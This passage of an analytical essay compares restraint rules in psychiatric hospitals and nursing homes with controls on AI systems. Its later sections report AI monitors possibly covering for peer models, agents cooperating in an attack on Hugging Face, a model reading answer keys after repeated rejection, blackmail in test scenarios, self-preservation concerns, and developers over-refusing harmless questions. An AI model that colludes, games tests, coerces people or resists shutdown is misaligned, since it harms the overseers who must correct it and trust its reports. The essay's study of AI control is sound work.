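*Effects of Ending the Use of Seclusion and Mechanical Restraint* also reports that months with less physical restraint tended to have fewer injuries from assaults. This is weak evidence that using less restraint makes wards safer, because staff restrain people in response to assaults. A month with fewer assaults would have less restraint and fewer injuries anyway.

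In the forensic centres, which treat people sent by the criminal courts, assaults on staff fell from 1.75 to 1.26 per 1,000 patient-days between 2011 and 2020. These centres already used almost no seclusion or mechanical restraint in 2011, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of giving them up.

### How much of the earlier restraint was necessary?

The fairest starting point for Pennsylvania is 2004, the first full year with data on assaults. That year, patients in the civil hospitals spent 58 minutes per 1,000 patient-days in seclusion or any kind of restraint. By 2020 this had fallen by 92 per cent, to about four and a half minutes. The number of episodes fell by only 21 per cent, from 2.38 to 1.88 per 1,000 patient-days. Neither of the two later studies found a significant rise in assaults on staff.

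So most of the time patients spent restrained in 2004 was probably not needed to prevent assaults. Staff may often have been right that a patient was dangerous when they stepped in, but wrong about how long the danger lasted. The pattern was similar in the 1990s. Mental Health America reports that by 2000 the hospitals had cut episodes of seclusion and restraint by 74 per cent and hours by 96 per cent, although nobody has comparable assault data for those years.

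A nurse in 1990 might still not have been able to untie the same patients safely. She had about half as many colleagues per patient as a nurse in 2000, no response team to call and fewer drugs to offer. Much of the responsibility for the excess restraint therefore lies with the people who decided how to staff and run the wards.

Other hospitals should not expect a 92 per cent reduction from a programme alone. Within a year, the Finnish wards halved the time patients spent in seclusion or restraint, and the London wards cut their use of a much broader set of measures by about a quarter in a few months. Neither trial found an increase in violence or conflict. These smaller reductions still suggest that a substantial part of ordinary restraint was avoidable on wards where staff regarded it as a last resort.

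## Which rules and inspections have limited restraint, and how do institutions get round them?

Reduction programmes mostly reach hospitals whose managers want to change, whereas rules and inspections also bind the others. The best evidence that a rule can work comes from Germany, where psychiatric hospitals strapped down fewer patients after the constitutional court required a judge to approve longer restraint. But they also locked more patients in rooms, a measure that did not need the same approval. Regulators in the United States and Denmark have seen similar substitutions.

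### The US hospital rule

Hospitals that take payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, must follow the restraint rule in the *Condition of participation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services revised the 1999 rule in 2006 after receiving about 4,200 comments, which it answered in the Federal Register.

| Requirement | Failure it is meant to stop |
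|---|---|
| Staff may use restraint or seclusion only to ensure someone's immediate physical safety | Use to punish, coerce or save work |
| No standing or "as needed" orders | Restraint as a routine response |
| Orders expire after 4 hours for adults, 2 hours at ages 9 to 17, and 1 hour under 9 | Restraint that continues because nobody reconsiders it |
| A face-to-face check within one hour | Missed illness or injury, and restraint that the patient does not need |
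| Release at the earliest possible time, whatever the order allows | Staff treating the time limit as the normal length |
| A report to CMS by the end of the next business day after learning of a death | Deaths that no outsider investigates |

The first requirement is much stricter than the standard in *Youngberg v. Romeo*, which did not require the danger to be immediate. The 1999 version set separate standards for restraint in medical care and for "behavior management", and many hospitals could not tell which one applied. In 2006 CMS merged the standards and replaced "behavior management", a phrase that could cover simple disobedience, with "violent or self-destructive behavior".

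After the merger, the time limits and the one-hour check still apply only when a patient is violent or self-destructive. For anyone else, such as a confused man who keeps pulling out his breathing tube, the hospital sets its own policy on how often a doctor must renew the order. A hospital could therefore avoid the stricter requirements by recording an agitated patient as confused, though it is unclear how often this happens.

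The rules leave a larger gap for drugs. A drug counts as a restraint only if the drug or its dose is not standard treatment for the patient's condition. So although a nurse may not tie a patient down on an "as needed" order, the nurse may still give a standard sedative on one. Several commenters told CMS that staff overused such drug orders for their own convenience. Others said the drugs helped patients control themselves and avoid restraint. CMS replied that the rule already forbids using a drug to restrain someone for convenience, but that ban is little help if the drug does not count as a restraint.

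The ban on standing orders means someone has to decide each time whether restraint is necessary. CMS also refused to allow trial releases, in which staff would untie a patient, watch for a while, and tie the patient up again under the same order. It reasoned that this amounted to an "as needed" order. The refusal closes a loophole, but it might also make staff slower to untie a patient they are unsure about.

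Despite the time limits, an adult could spend a whole day in restraints on six orders without a visit from a doctor, because the doctor can renew an order by telephone and does not have to see the patient until 24 hours have passed. CMS took the limits from a private accrediting body and knew of no research showing that shorter orders work better. Advocacy groups had asked for limits of half an hour for children, one hour for adolescents and two hours for adults. Pennsylvania's state hospitals already limited every order to an hour.

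### The dispute over the one-hour check

Under the 1999 version, a doctor or another practitioner licensed to order restraint independently had to see the patient within an hour. The visit was meant to find any illness causing the behaviour and to decide whether the restraint should continue. One commenter, a nurse with a doctorate, described a man with heart failure who became confused from lack of oxygen. Nurses tied him down, and he drowned in the fluid in his lungs.

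Almost every doctor who commented opposed the requirement. Hospitals put its cost at $62,000 to $750,000 a year. Some commenters predicted that staff would give patients more drugs to avoid triggering a visit, or skip seclusion and go straight to restraint so that the doctor had to come only once. Several organisations sued to block the requirement and lost in 2000, but CMS weakened it in 2006 by letting a trained nurse do the check and consult the doctor as soon as possible afterwards.

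A reasonable argument for the change was that a nurse is already in the building and can often reach the patient sooner than a doctor. Supporters of a stricter rule pointed to Pennsylvania, where a doctor had to examine the patient within half an hour of giving a verbal order. CMS asked the state for its data and concluded that nobody could separate the effect of the examination from the effects of the state's other changes.

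But the check became less independent, because the rule does not bar a nurse from the same ward from doing it. One commenter had wanted the patient's doctor to come in person, because someone uninvolved in the incident could judge more fairly whether staff had acted out of convenience or retaliation. CMS called this unnecessarily burdensome.

Another commenter alleged that hospitals were dodging the check by releasing patients just before the hour was up and restraining them again under a new order. CMS answered that the check is required even if the restraint has ended. The allegation came with no figures, so we can't tell whether the practice was common.

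Staff can also log regular checks without protecting the patient. A commenter described two patients who died in restraints and seclusion. Nursing logs recorded a check every 15 minutes, but rigor mortis had set in by the time paramedics arrived, which meant that both patients had been dead for hours. Staff had only looked through a window. CMS agreed that staff have to enter the room to monitor someone properly. However, the rule lets each hospital decide how often staff must check, unless the patient is both restrained and secluded, when staff must watch continuously.

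### Deaths that hospitals did not report

Death reports were meant to fill the gap in national records that the *Hartford Courant* and GAO had found. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Reporting of Deaths Related to Restraint and Seclusion* (2006) tested whether they did. Investigators compared CMS's list of deaths with those of state inspection agencies, patient advocacy agencies and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They found 104 deaths between August 1999 and the end of 2004, 44 of which hospitals had not reported to CMS. Fewer than a third of the reports hospitals made arrived on time.

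The true share of unreported deaths was probably higher, because the comparison covered only deaths that at least one agency knew about. CMS also seems to have underestimated the problem. In 2006 it expected fewer than ten such deaths a year in hospitals, but the investigators had documented about 19 a year.

Some hospitals may not have understood their duty to report deaths. Only 52 per cent of state inspection agencies had ever sent hospitals information about it. At the time, hospitals had to report only deaths linked to restraint for behaviour, and the investigators thought some hospitals might struggle to tell this from medical restraint. Hospitals also had little reason to fear punishment. The only penalty was expulsion from Medicare, and an agency is unlikely to cut off a hospital's main source of income over a missing report. Congress had considered smaller penalties, including fines,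 in 1999 but did not pass them, and the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS ask Congress again.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services responded with a letter restating the duties and deadlines. The final rule, issued that December, extended the duty to report deaths to medical restraint and clarified which later deaths count. Hospitals must now report any death that occurs during restraint or seclusion or within 24 hours of release. They must also report any death within a week if the restraint may reasonably have contributed. If staff used only soft wrist restraints, the hospital records the death in its own log instead.

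CMS declined to require reports of injuries. It also refused to make hospitals report how often they used restraint, arguing that the burden would probably lead them to under-report. This is a fair worry about self-reported figures, but without those reports CMS would hear about restraint mainly when someone died.

### How nursing-home inspectors check

Inspectors of US nursing homes rely less on the home's own account. In its 2015 instructions, CMS told them not to decide from the home's records alone whether a device was a restraint. If the home had recorded that it was not a restraint but the inspector found otherwise, the inspector's finding stood. Inspectors had to observe care on several shifts, then compare what they saw with interviews and records. They also had to consider whether the home was using restraint because it was short of staff.

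The October 2023 version of the form from CMS keeps this combination:

- **Observation.** Inspectors watch how staff treat confused or wandering residents at the busiest times, such as mornings, meals and baths. They note how often staff release a restraint and whether the resident pulls at it or calls for help.
- **Interviews.** They ask residents what staff tried before the device and who requested it. They ask care staff how they divide their time between residents, and ask nurses what plan there is for reducing the device's use.
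- **Records.** They look for the medical symptom that justifies the restraint, the milder measures that staff tried, and any later reassessment.

Combining records, staff accounts and direct observation helps because each can expose weaknesses in the others. Suppose a resident's care plan lists a lap belt that she can undo, and the aides agree. The inspector has staff ask her to undo it, without telling her how. If she can't, the belt is a restraint, despite the care plan and the aides' account.

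Inspectors still see only some residents on a few days, and staff may behave differently while they are there. The protocol's effect is also hard to measure, because every home in the federal programmes faces the same kind of inspection, which leaves no comparison group. Inspection can uncover misuse without ending it, as it did for years at the State Hospital in Scotland and Ward 10A in New Zealand.

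### Germany puts a judge at the bedside

In Germany, the outside check applies to individual patients during restraint or soon afterwards. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional requirements regarding the use of physical restraints on patients* (2018) describes the two cases behind it. In Bavaria, a doctor had a man strapped to a bed at seven points, including his chest and forehead, for eight of the roughly twelve hours he spent in hospital. In Baden-Württemberg, doctors repeatedly ordered five-point restraint for a patient over several days. State law there required only a doctor's order.

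Someone confined to a psychiatric hospital by a judge's order can still move around the ward, or at least the room. Strapping down all the patient's limbs takes away even this freedom, so the court held that it is a separate loss of liberty and needs its own judicial decision. The only exception is restraint that staff expect to last about half an hour or less. In principle, a staff member must also stay with the patient one-to-one.

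In an emergency, doctors can still restrain a patient before a judge decides, but they must then seek a decision without delay. The court required judges to be on call from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., so a patient strapped down at night will usually wait until morning for a decision.

Since 2015, psychiatric hospitals in Baden-Württemberg have had to report every coercive measure to a state registry, which made the ruling's effect easier to measure there. *Effect of the introduction of immediate judge's decisions in 2018* (Flammer, Hirsch and Steinert, 2021) compared the year before the ruling with the year after.

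| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with mechanical restraint | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| Admissions with seclusion | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Admissions with either | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Admissions with forced medication | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Episodes of mechanical restraint | 17,130 | 10,923 |
| Of these, no longer than 30 minutes | 314 | 1,147 |
| Episodes of seclusion | 9,716 | 14,448 |

Restraints long enough to need a judge's approval fell by 42 per cent, from 16,816 to 9,776, while restraints of up to half an hour more than tripled. Some of these shorter restraints were probably a real improvement, with staff releasing patients sooner. But Flammer and colleagues also suggest that staff may have forced medication on patients earlier to keep restraint within the limit.

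Seclusion rose by 4,732 episodes, about three-quarters of the fall in restraint. One hospital's data are missing for 2017, which exaggerates the rise in seclusion and hides some of the fall in restraint. Measured against the average for 2015 to 2017, the rise in seclusion was a little over half the fall in restraint. Either way, much of the reduction probably came from hospitals secluding patients instead of restraining them. Seclusion did not require a judge's visit, and the law did not require constant one-to-one supervision of secluded patients. Some hospitals that had never used seclusion had to install rooms for it.

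The court considered mechanical restraint more intrusive than seclusion, so this substitution was not simply evasion. The court relied on a randomised trial in which patients rated the two about equally while in hospital, but a year later those who had been strapped down reported more distress and humiliation. Other patients may find being locked up alone more frightening, so the German psychiatric association recommends offering a choice where possible.

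The share of patients who experienced restraint or seclusion still fell by 12 per cent, so substitution did not cancel the whole benefit. The ruling may not have caused all of this fall, because the psychiatric association published a national guideline on preventing coercion on the same day, and the two effects can't be separated. The patients may also have differed between the two years. But the figures for 2015 and 2016 were very similar to those for 2017, so restraint was not already falling before the ruling.

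The study provides little evidence about safety because only one hospital had long-term data on violence. Its staff reported 47 per cent more violent incidents in 2019 than in 2017, which is worrying, but data from one hospital aren't enough to establish whether the ruling caused the increase.

#### What the judges cost

Judges' visits are expensive. In *Estimating costs of bedside assessment by a judge*, Hirsch, Flammer and Steinert (2024) put the cost at about €251 per decision, based on three and a half hours of a judge's time and an hour and a half of a doctor's. Dividing the total cost by the fall in episodes gives €872 for each restraint or seclusion avoided, if the legal change and the guideline caused the entire fall. The visits also took some of the doctors' time away from other patients.

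The same paper reports that hours in restraint or seclusion fell by 17.9 per cent and that each hour avoided cost about €43. These figures are unreliable because Hirsch and colleagues appear to have multiplied the number of episodes by the median total time per affected admission, which can include several episodes. They also call the rise in forced medication insignificant, although their 2021 paper found it statistically significant.

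#### When the pandemic came

Some of the improvement soon disappeared. The share of adult admissions with any coercive measure rose from 6.5 per cent in 2019 to 8.1 per cent in 2020, according to *Increase in coercive measures in psychiatric hospitals in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Flammer, Eisele and colleagues, 2022). Seclusion rose from 3.6 to 5.1 per cent of admissions, but mechanical restraint only from 3.9 to 4.2 per cent, and the number of restraint episodes fell.

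The use of straps, which needed a judge, therefore held fairly steady, while seclusion, which didn't, grew quickly. We would expect this if the judges were limiting what hospitals did, but infection control is another likely explanation, because hospitals had to isolate infected patients and straps don't do that. Fewer voluntary patients also came to hospital, so a larger share of patients were there against their will.

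Restraint increased after an earlier change in German law. For some months in 2012 and 2013, a legal gap meant that doctors could not medicate patients against their will. Seclusion and restraint doubled, as did patients' assaults on staff, according to earlier research described in *Involuntary Medication, Seclusion, and Restraint in German Psychiatric Hospitals* (Flammer and Steinert, 2015). Other things may have changed in those months too, but if the legal gap was the cause, banning one form of coercion led to more of another and made the wards more dangerous.

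### Belts, drugs and diagnoses in US nursing homes

After Congress restricted physical restraint in US nursing homes in 1987, the share of residents restrained fell from about 21 per cent in 1991 to under 5 per cent in 2007, by CMS's figures. Many residents were also taking antipsychotic drugs, which can restrain people by sedating them. The national figures don't follow individual residents, so they can't show how often homes replaced physical restraint with drugs.

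In 2012 CMS began a campaign to reduce antipsychotic use among nursing home residents with dementia, and published each home's rate of use. The share of long-stay residents who received the drugs fell from about 24 per cent in late 2011 to under 15 per cent a decade later. Some of this fall may have come from FDA warnings that the drugs raise the risk of death in older people with dementia.

Part of the reported fall in antipsychotic use probably came from homes recording more schizophrenia diagnoses, rather than from prescribing less. CMS's measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia because antipsychotics are a standard treatment for it, so a home could improve its rate by recording the diagnosis and continuing the drug. In 2021 the health department's inspector general reported that nearly a third of the residents listed by homes as having schizophrenia in 2018 had no Medicare claims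 for that diagnosis. A second report, in 2022, found that such unsupported listings had risen by 194 per cent between 2015 and 2019.

Some residents with no claim for schizophrenia may still have it, since a person can live with the illness for decades without recent treatment. But it rarely begins in old age, so a real increase of this size is hard to believe. The 2022 report also found that the share of long-stay residents receiving some kind of psychotropic drug stayed at about 80 per cent from 2011 to 2019. As antipsychotic use fell, homes gave more residents anticonvulsants, which the measure did not count. Anticonvulsants also treat epilepsy and pain, so not every extra prescription was a substitute for an antipsychotic.

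In 2023 CMS began auditing schizophrenia diagnoses in nursing homes and lowering the public quality ratings of homes that had recorded them wrongly. In June 2025 it announced that it would count antipsychotic use from insurance claims as well as the homes' own assessments. It estimated that this would raise the reported national rate of antipsychotic use from about 14.6 to 17 per cent. Using claims makes it harder for a home to leave out a prescription, but claims can't show whether the diagnosis behind it is correct.

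### Denmark's target

Denmark set a target for reducing restraint instead of changing who approves it. In 2014 the government and the regions, which run the hospitals, agreed to halve the number of patients in mechanical restraint by 2020 and to reduce coercion overall. The Danish Health Authority's monitoring showed that mechanical restraint fell by less than half, while more patients received sedatives by force.

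Danish wards generally may not lock a patient alone in a room, so staff who stopped using straps had fewer alternatives than their German colleagues. Forced sedation may have replaced some of the restraint, but a rise in severely ill patients could also have increased sedation. The agreement covered coercion as a whole, but only mechanical restraint had a numerical target, which gave hospitals a reason to concentrate on it.

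### Which checks change what staff do?

Writing down when staff may use restraint seems to achieve little on its own. Flammer and colleagues report that new laws in Finland and Poland, and an earlier one in Denmark, did not reduce coercion. They contrast these with US rules that restricted restraint to defined situations and made funding depend on compliance. Two studies found the US rules effective, but one covered a single acute ward where other things had also changed, so it is weak evidence about the national rules.

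The German requirement has the best evidence of effect. It probably worked more because asking for permission took effort than because judges refused it. In 2019 half of all restraint episodes ended within about six hours, so many must have been over before a judge arrived. But staff knew that a longer restraint would mean applying to the court and keeping a colleague at the bedside. In the model of staff decisions, the ruling raised the burden of restraint, *c*, but not that of seclusion, so the model would predict more seclusion.

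The one-hour check and the expiry times in the US rule might work in the same way, but there is no good evidence of what either achieves on its own. A nurse's check takes the ward much less effort than a judge's visit, and a telephone renewal takes even less, so both probably have a smaller effect on staff. The check can still save the life of a patient whose confusion has a physical cause.

Observation logs and death reports can easily become a formality if nobody checks them against other evidence. The inspector general found the missing deaths by matching several agencies' lists, and nursing-home inspectors can find an unrecorded restraint by watching a resident try to stand. Illinois had no such check for its schools, so it could not tell whether conduct had improved or staff were just filling in the forms better.

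Regulators also need to count the likely substitutes for restraint. Baden-Württemberg's registry recorded mechanical restraint, seclusion and forced medication at the same hospitals, so researchers could see that increases in the other two offset much of the fall in mechanical restraint. If the registry had recorded only mechanical restraint, the ruling would have seemed to cut coercion by more than a third.

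## How far does the comparison between patients and AI systems hold?

The comparison holds fairly well for the people who apply a control, but much less well for the patients and AI systems under it. Nurses and AI developers both restrict a party that has little say, and both can gain something besides safety. But patients can suffer, whereas nobody knows whether AI systems can. An AI system might also do far more damage than any patient.

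### What carries over

A developer has even more power over its systems than a hospital has over its patients. It can retrain a model, read what the model writes and shut it down. Patients can tell an inspector what happened to them. An AI system can also complain, but its developer has shaped what it writes about itself, so neither a complaint nor the lack of one proves much. The blog post *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* describes a related "gaming problem", in which developers and AI systems may have an incentive to game whatever signs people use to detect consciousness. Users can give better evidence that a control is badly aimed, because they can report that a system refused a harmless request, though they rarely learn why.

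Developers also keep most of the records, run many of the tests and decide what to call a dangerous incident, so they can describe events in a way that justifies what they did, as ward staff can. They often use one model to check another, which has no parallel in hospitals, and an AI monitor might side with the system it is watching. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five models for signs of concern about other AI agents and found that Claude and Gemini showed more concern for agents from their own model family. Nobody has established that such concern leads a monitor to cover for another agent, but if it did, the records would understate the danger, whereas ward staff who write up their own restraints are more likely to overstate it.

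Developers could also treat any resistance as a sign of danger, as staff at Ward 10A in New Zealand probably did. This is more reasonable with AI than with patients, because a system that evades a monitor is using one of the abilities its developer fears, while a patient who bangs on a locked door may just want to get out. But an agent that works around a restriction may only be trying to finish its assigned task.

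The way people treat an AI system may also provoke the behaviour that seems to justify controlling it, much as restraint can make a patient agitated. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, showed more signs of frustration and broke rules more often when researchers repeatedly rejected its answers. Its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. The researchers call these results preliminary, and a blocked website or a refused permission may not have the same effect as a rejected answer.

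Finally, bad decisions mostly harm people other than those who make them. A patient suffers from an unnecessary restraint, and a user loses out when a chatbot refuses to answer a reasonable question about medicine. The developer notices that loss only if the user complains or leaves. When a developer leaves out a needed control, the public may suffer most of the harm.

### What does not carry over

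The most obvious difference is moral status, meaning whether a being matters for its own sake. Nobody doubts that patients do, but even people who study the question are unsure whether AI systems do. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90 per cent chance that such systems are possible in principle, 20 per cent that one would exist by 2030, and 50 per cent by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find the idea plausible or important. Other researchers argue that consciousness probably requires a living organism.

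Developers can also copy AI systems, which makes small risks add up. If a system has a probability *p* of causing serious harm on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each task carries a one-in-a-million risk of an incident, the chance of at least one incident in a million tasks is about 63 per cent. A hospital could ignore a one-in-a-million risk in a single patient, but a developer running a million copies of an AI system could not.

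Copying also makes it easier to find out whether a control is necessary. A developer can run the same model on the same task with and without a restriction, in a test environment where it can do little damage, whereas staff who seclude a patient never learn what would have happened otherwise. These tests have limits because models can sometimes detect an evaluation. Jhaveri and colleagues add that most evaluators start with a fresh copy, so they may miss how a model behaves after a long run of failures.

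A developer can pause a system and later restart it from the same saved state. The nearest equivalent for a patient would be heavy sedation, a severe measure with medical risks. Pausing an AI system may be mild, since the stored system does nothing in the meantime and the pause mainly disrupts the people who were relying on it.

Danger also changes differently in patients and AI systems. Staff on Ward 10A seemed to overestimate some patients' danger because they relied on old information. A developer who relies on tests of last year's model is more likely to underestimate the danger, because the new version may be able to do things the old one could not. Staff should release a patient who has calmed down, but there may be no natural point at which to release an AI system. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* argues that people would have to contain and align a self-improving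 superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity". If so, a control that never ends may still serve its purpose.

The worst failures could be much worse with AI systems than with patients, and some might be impossible to undo. AI agents have already cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to Cassel and colleagues, the research group METR investigated and found that agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". Some sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that the danger developers are guarding against isn't purely imaginary.

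An emergency-only rule like the one for US hospitals would therefore work badly for AI, because a developer that waited for an AI agent to start stealing data before limiting its access might act too late. In this respect, the agent is more like a bank teller than a patient. Banks limit every teller's access to money without waiting for one to steal, and few people object, although tellers have agreed to the job and are paid for it. For AI, the test of drift has to be whether a standing control still matches the risk it was meant to address.

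### The threshold for a developer

The model of staff decisions on a ward can also describe a developer's choices. The threshold is still (*c* − *a*)/*L*, but *c* is now what the control costs the developer, *a* is what it saves the developer, and *L* is what the developer itself would lose if the harm happened. The numbers below are again invented.

Suppose an extra month of safety testing before a release costs a developer 20 and saves it money only if the testing prevents an accident. If an accident would cost the developer 100, it will test only when the risk of one is above 20/100, or 20 per cent. But if the accident would cost society 10,000, the testing is worth doing when the risk is above 20/10,000, or 0.2 per cent. At any risk between those two figures, a developer that considers only its own costs will skip testing that is worthwhile for society.

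The gap remains under some changes to the assumptions. If waiting for a useful product also costs users 80, society's threshold rises to 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. If the testing would prevent only half of accidents, all of these thresholds double. A law that made the developer pay 1,000 for an accident would lower its threshold from 20 to 2 per cent. However, a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability is least effective for the largest disasters. Competition raises the developer's threshold, since a month's delay costs more when a rival is about to release its own model.

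Some controls are cheap for the developer, such as refusing every question about a sensitive subject. If this costs the developer 1 in lost business and saves it 3 in complaints, bad publicity and staff time, its threshold is (1 − 3)/100. That is below zero, so the developer will keep the refusal even if the questions pose no risk. If users lose 50 in useful answers, and a harmful answer would do 1,000 in damage to society, society should want the refusal only if the risk is above (1 + 50 − 3)/1,000, or 4.8 per cent.

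| | Extra month of testing | Blanket refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | 20 | 1 |
| Saving to the developer | 0 | 3 |
| Cost to users | 80 | 50 |
| Developer's loss from the harm | 100 | 100 |
| Society's loss from the harm | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Developer acts above | 20% | Any risk, even zero |
| Society should want it above | 1% | 4.8% |

A developer is likely to underuse controls that are expensive and protect outsiders, and to overuse those that are cheap and keep its systems or users compliant. The same company could therefore be too cautious and too reckless at once. The usual problem on a psychiatric ward is different, because blame for injuries mostly pushes staff towards too much restraint.

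The model leaves out people who care about the public for its own sake, and a developer run by such people would adopt costly controls more readily. Customers also limit the overuse of restrictions when they can see them and switch to another product. They can do little about a restriction they don't know about or one that every company applies.

### If AI systems have interests

The model so far includes only the burdens that a control places on people. If AI systems have interests too, many ordinary safety measures could harm them. Cassel and colleagues report that Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims argued in 2025 that confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown are all "prima facie" harms to such systems, so each needs a justification, though it may well have one. Many safety tests also work by deceiving the system about its situation, which Jhaveri and colleagues give as another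 example of this conflict between safety and welfare. *AI Welfare Risks* likewise finds a partial tension with safety, because restricting what a system may do, or training it by reinforcement, could harm it.

Kathleen Finlinson is a co-founder of Eleos AI Research, which studies AI consciousness and welfare. In *Control, Cooperation and AI Welfare*, a talk to control researchers, Finlinson (2025) accepts that control is bad for AI welfare in some respects, since it thwarts whatever goals a system has. But she argues that it can be justified, because people may defend themselves against systems they think will try to destroy them. She also expects most AI systems that matter morally to exist in the future, so a peaceful transition to advanced AI could do more for AI welfare than lighter controls on today's systems would. Even if current systems do have moral status, she puts the scale of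 the problem at no more than 100,000 to a few million human equivalents. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* summarises a related argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare.

The self-defence argument covers only controls that guard against a real threat. The argument from the future is much looser, because a company could describe almost any restriction as helping the transition go smoothly, including one that mainly saved it money. Finlinson also believes that the norms people set now will shape how they treat AI systems later, which is a reason to avoid careless control as well as to accept necessary control.

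Finlinson wants developers to add cooperation to control. For example, a developer could let a system choose between doing its research task and admitting that it has goals its developers did not intend. If it admitted this, the developer would stop using it for research but give it something it wanted, such as computing time. A system without such goals should do the research, so an admission would be evidence of misalignment. The scheme works only if the system is coherent enough to weigh the offer and trusts the developer to honor it. She therefore thinks developers should never make fake offers of cooperation, although she accepts that they may need to test systems with fake chances to escape.

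Jhaveri and colleagues treat welfare as a safety issue, whatever the moral status of AI. They use "functional welfare" to mean welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals. They cite an experiment in which researchers strengthened a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with desperation, and the model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario rose from 22 to 72 per cent. A model could therefore be safe in a short test and less safe after a long task that has gone badly, even if its goals have not changed.

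Most of the strong results, however, come from editing a model's internal activity directly. In one study, models with an artificially strengthened "pain" pattern chose to harm the user in 25 to 75 per cent of trials, but without this editing, a context that activated the same pattern never led to the harmful choice. As a remedy, Jhaveri and colleagues suggest training models towards better functional welfare, and in their experiment further training reduced both signs of frustration and rule-breaking. But if a model had real interests, training that removed only the signs of frustration would resemble sedating a patient so that staff no longer hear complaints. Measuring several indicators at once, as they did, makes this mistake less likely but can't show whether the model feels anything.

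Experts disagree about how much safety and welfare conflict. In Caviola and Saad's survey, respondents mentioned both that better-aligned systems would need less coercive control and that welfare protections could make AI harder to control.

### The case against AI rights

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio opposes rights for AI systems mainly because he worries about losing the ability to turn AI off. Landymore reports in *Drive to Survive* that Bengio told *The Guardian* that leading models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". In a 2025 article in *Science*, quoted in *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, Bengio and Eric Elmoznino argue that a sufficiently intelligent system with the goal of surviving would try to control humans or get rid of them. They compare the problem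 with nuclear disarmament, which is hard even though nobody thinks bombs have a right to exist. They would rather people built AI systems that seem and work more like tools.

The blog post agrees with much of this, including the preference for tools, but objects that not all forms of self-preservation are dangerous. People may restrict someone who carries an infectious disease, for example, but only in proportion to the threat. This duty of proportion is close to the principle of the least restrictive alternative in psychiatry. The post also warns that a misaligned system without a right to survive might be less willing to cooperate. *AI alignment versus AI ethical treatment* (2025) also considers avoiding the conflict by not creating systems that merit moral consideration, but warns that this may be unrealistic.

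Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, starts from the claim that AI systems feel nothing. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he argues that giving them rights would make them much harder to contain, and that people may find it impossible to control a system that believes it is conscious and entitled to their care. He criticises the AI company Anthropic for training its model, Claude, on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*, he argued in an earlier essay that belief in AI consciousness would worsen people's delusions, dependence and political divisions. However, Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman would consider rights for AI systems if he saw evidence of consciousness.

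Suleyman's worry about training does not depend on whether he is right about consciousness, since a system trained to expect rights might resist control either way. But if a system were trained to deny that it has interests, its denials would not be evidence that it has none. Suleyman also has a commercial stake in whether AI can have interests, because companies that sell AI would have fewer obligations if it could not.

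In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists and other experts, Pope Leo XIV (2026) called machines tools rather than persons. He said that giving AI rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility for harm. Injured people might have "to confront a faceless entity", in the English wording given by Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. This objection would apply even to a harmless AI system, because a company could still blame the system for the company's own decisions.

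None of these arguments supports using controls for convenience. Leo XIV also asked for shared standards, independent supervision and clear ways to hold people accountable, so that others can challenge decisions about AI. Someone could reject AI rights completely and still want outsiders to check whether a company's controls are there for safety.

### Harm without AI welfare

Users are worse off when controls drift, even if AI systems feel nothing. A patient who asks a chatbot about the safe dose of a painkiller may need the answer, and refusing a harmless question protects no one. Monitoring meant to catch dangerous use could also expose private conversations if staff began reading them for other reasons.

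Drift can also make the public less safe, because it uses up the attention of the people who check for danger. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor flags nine of those ten, along with 1 per cent of the harmless actions, so staff receive nine real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If they have time to check 500 randomly chosen alarms a day, they will find a real one about every two days.

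Now suppose managers also set the monitor to flag anything that might embarrass the company, which adds another 10,000 alarms a day. Staff who still check 500 will find a real danger only about every four days, half as often as before. The company could avoid this by ranking the alarms by danger or hiring more reviewers, but if it widened the monitor because it was cheap, it may not want to pay for either.

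Excessive controls can also drive people away from safer products. If a chatbot keeps refusing a user's harmless questions, the user may switch to one with fewer safeguards. Engineers who face pointless restrictions may ask for exemptions that later let something dangerous through. Managers may take a high number of refusals as a sign of caution and feel less need to pay for an extra month of testing.

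## Which AI controls already serve purposes besides safety?

Developers and governments already use several AI controls for purposes besides preventing harm, and they often admit it. OpenAI hid its models' reasoning partly to keep a competitive advantage. China's safety standards for chatbots cover political dissent as well as terrorism.

It is much harder to show that a control has drifted beyond the risk that justified it. Of five prominent controls, only ChatGPT's practice of switching users to a stricter model comes close to a proven case, and there is little evidence even for that one.

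### Hidden reasoning

Most leading models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, may show anyone checking a model that it plans to cheat or deceive. When OpenAI released its first model of this kind in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of it.

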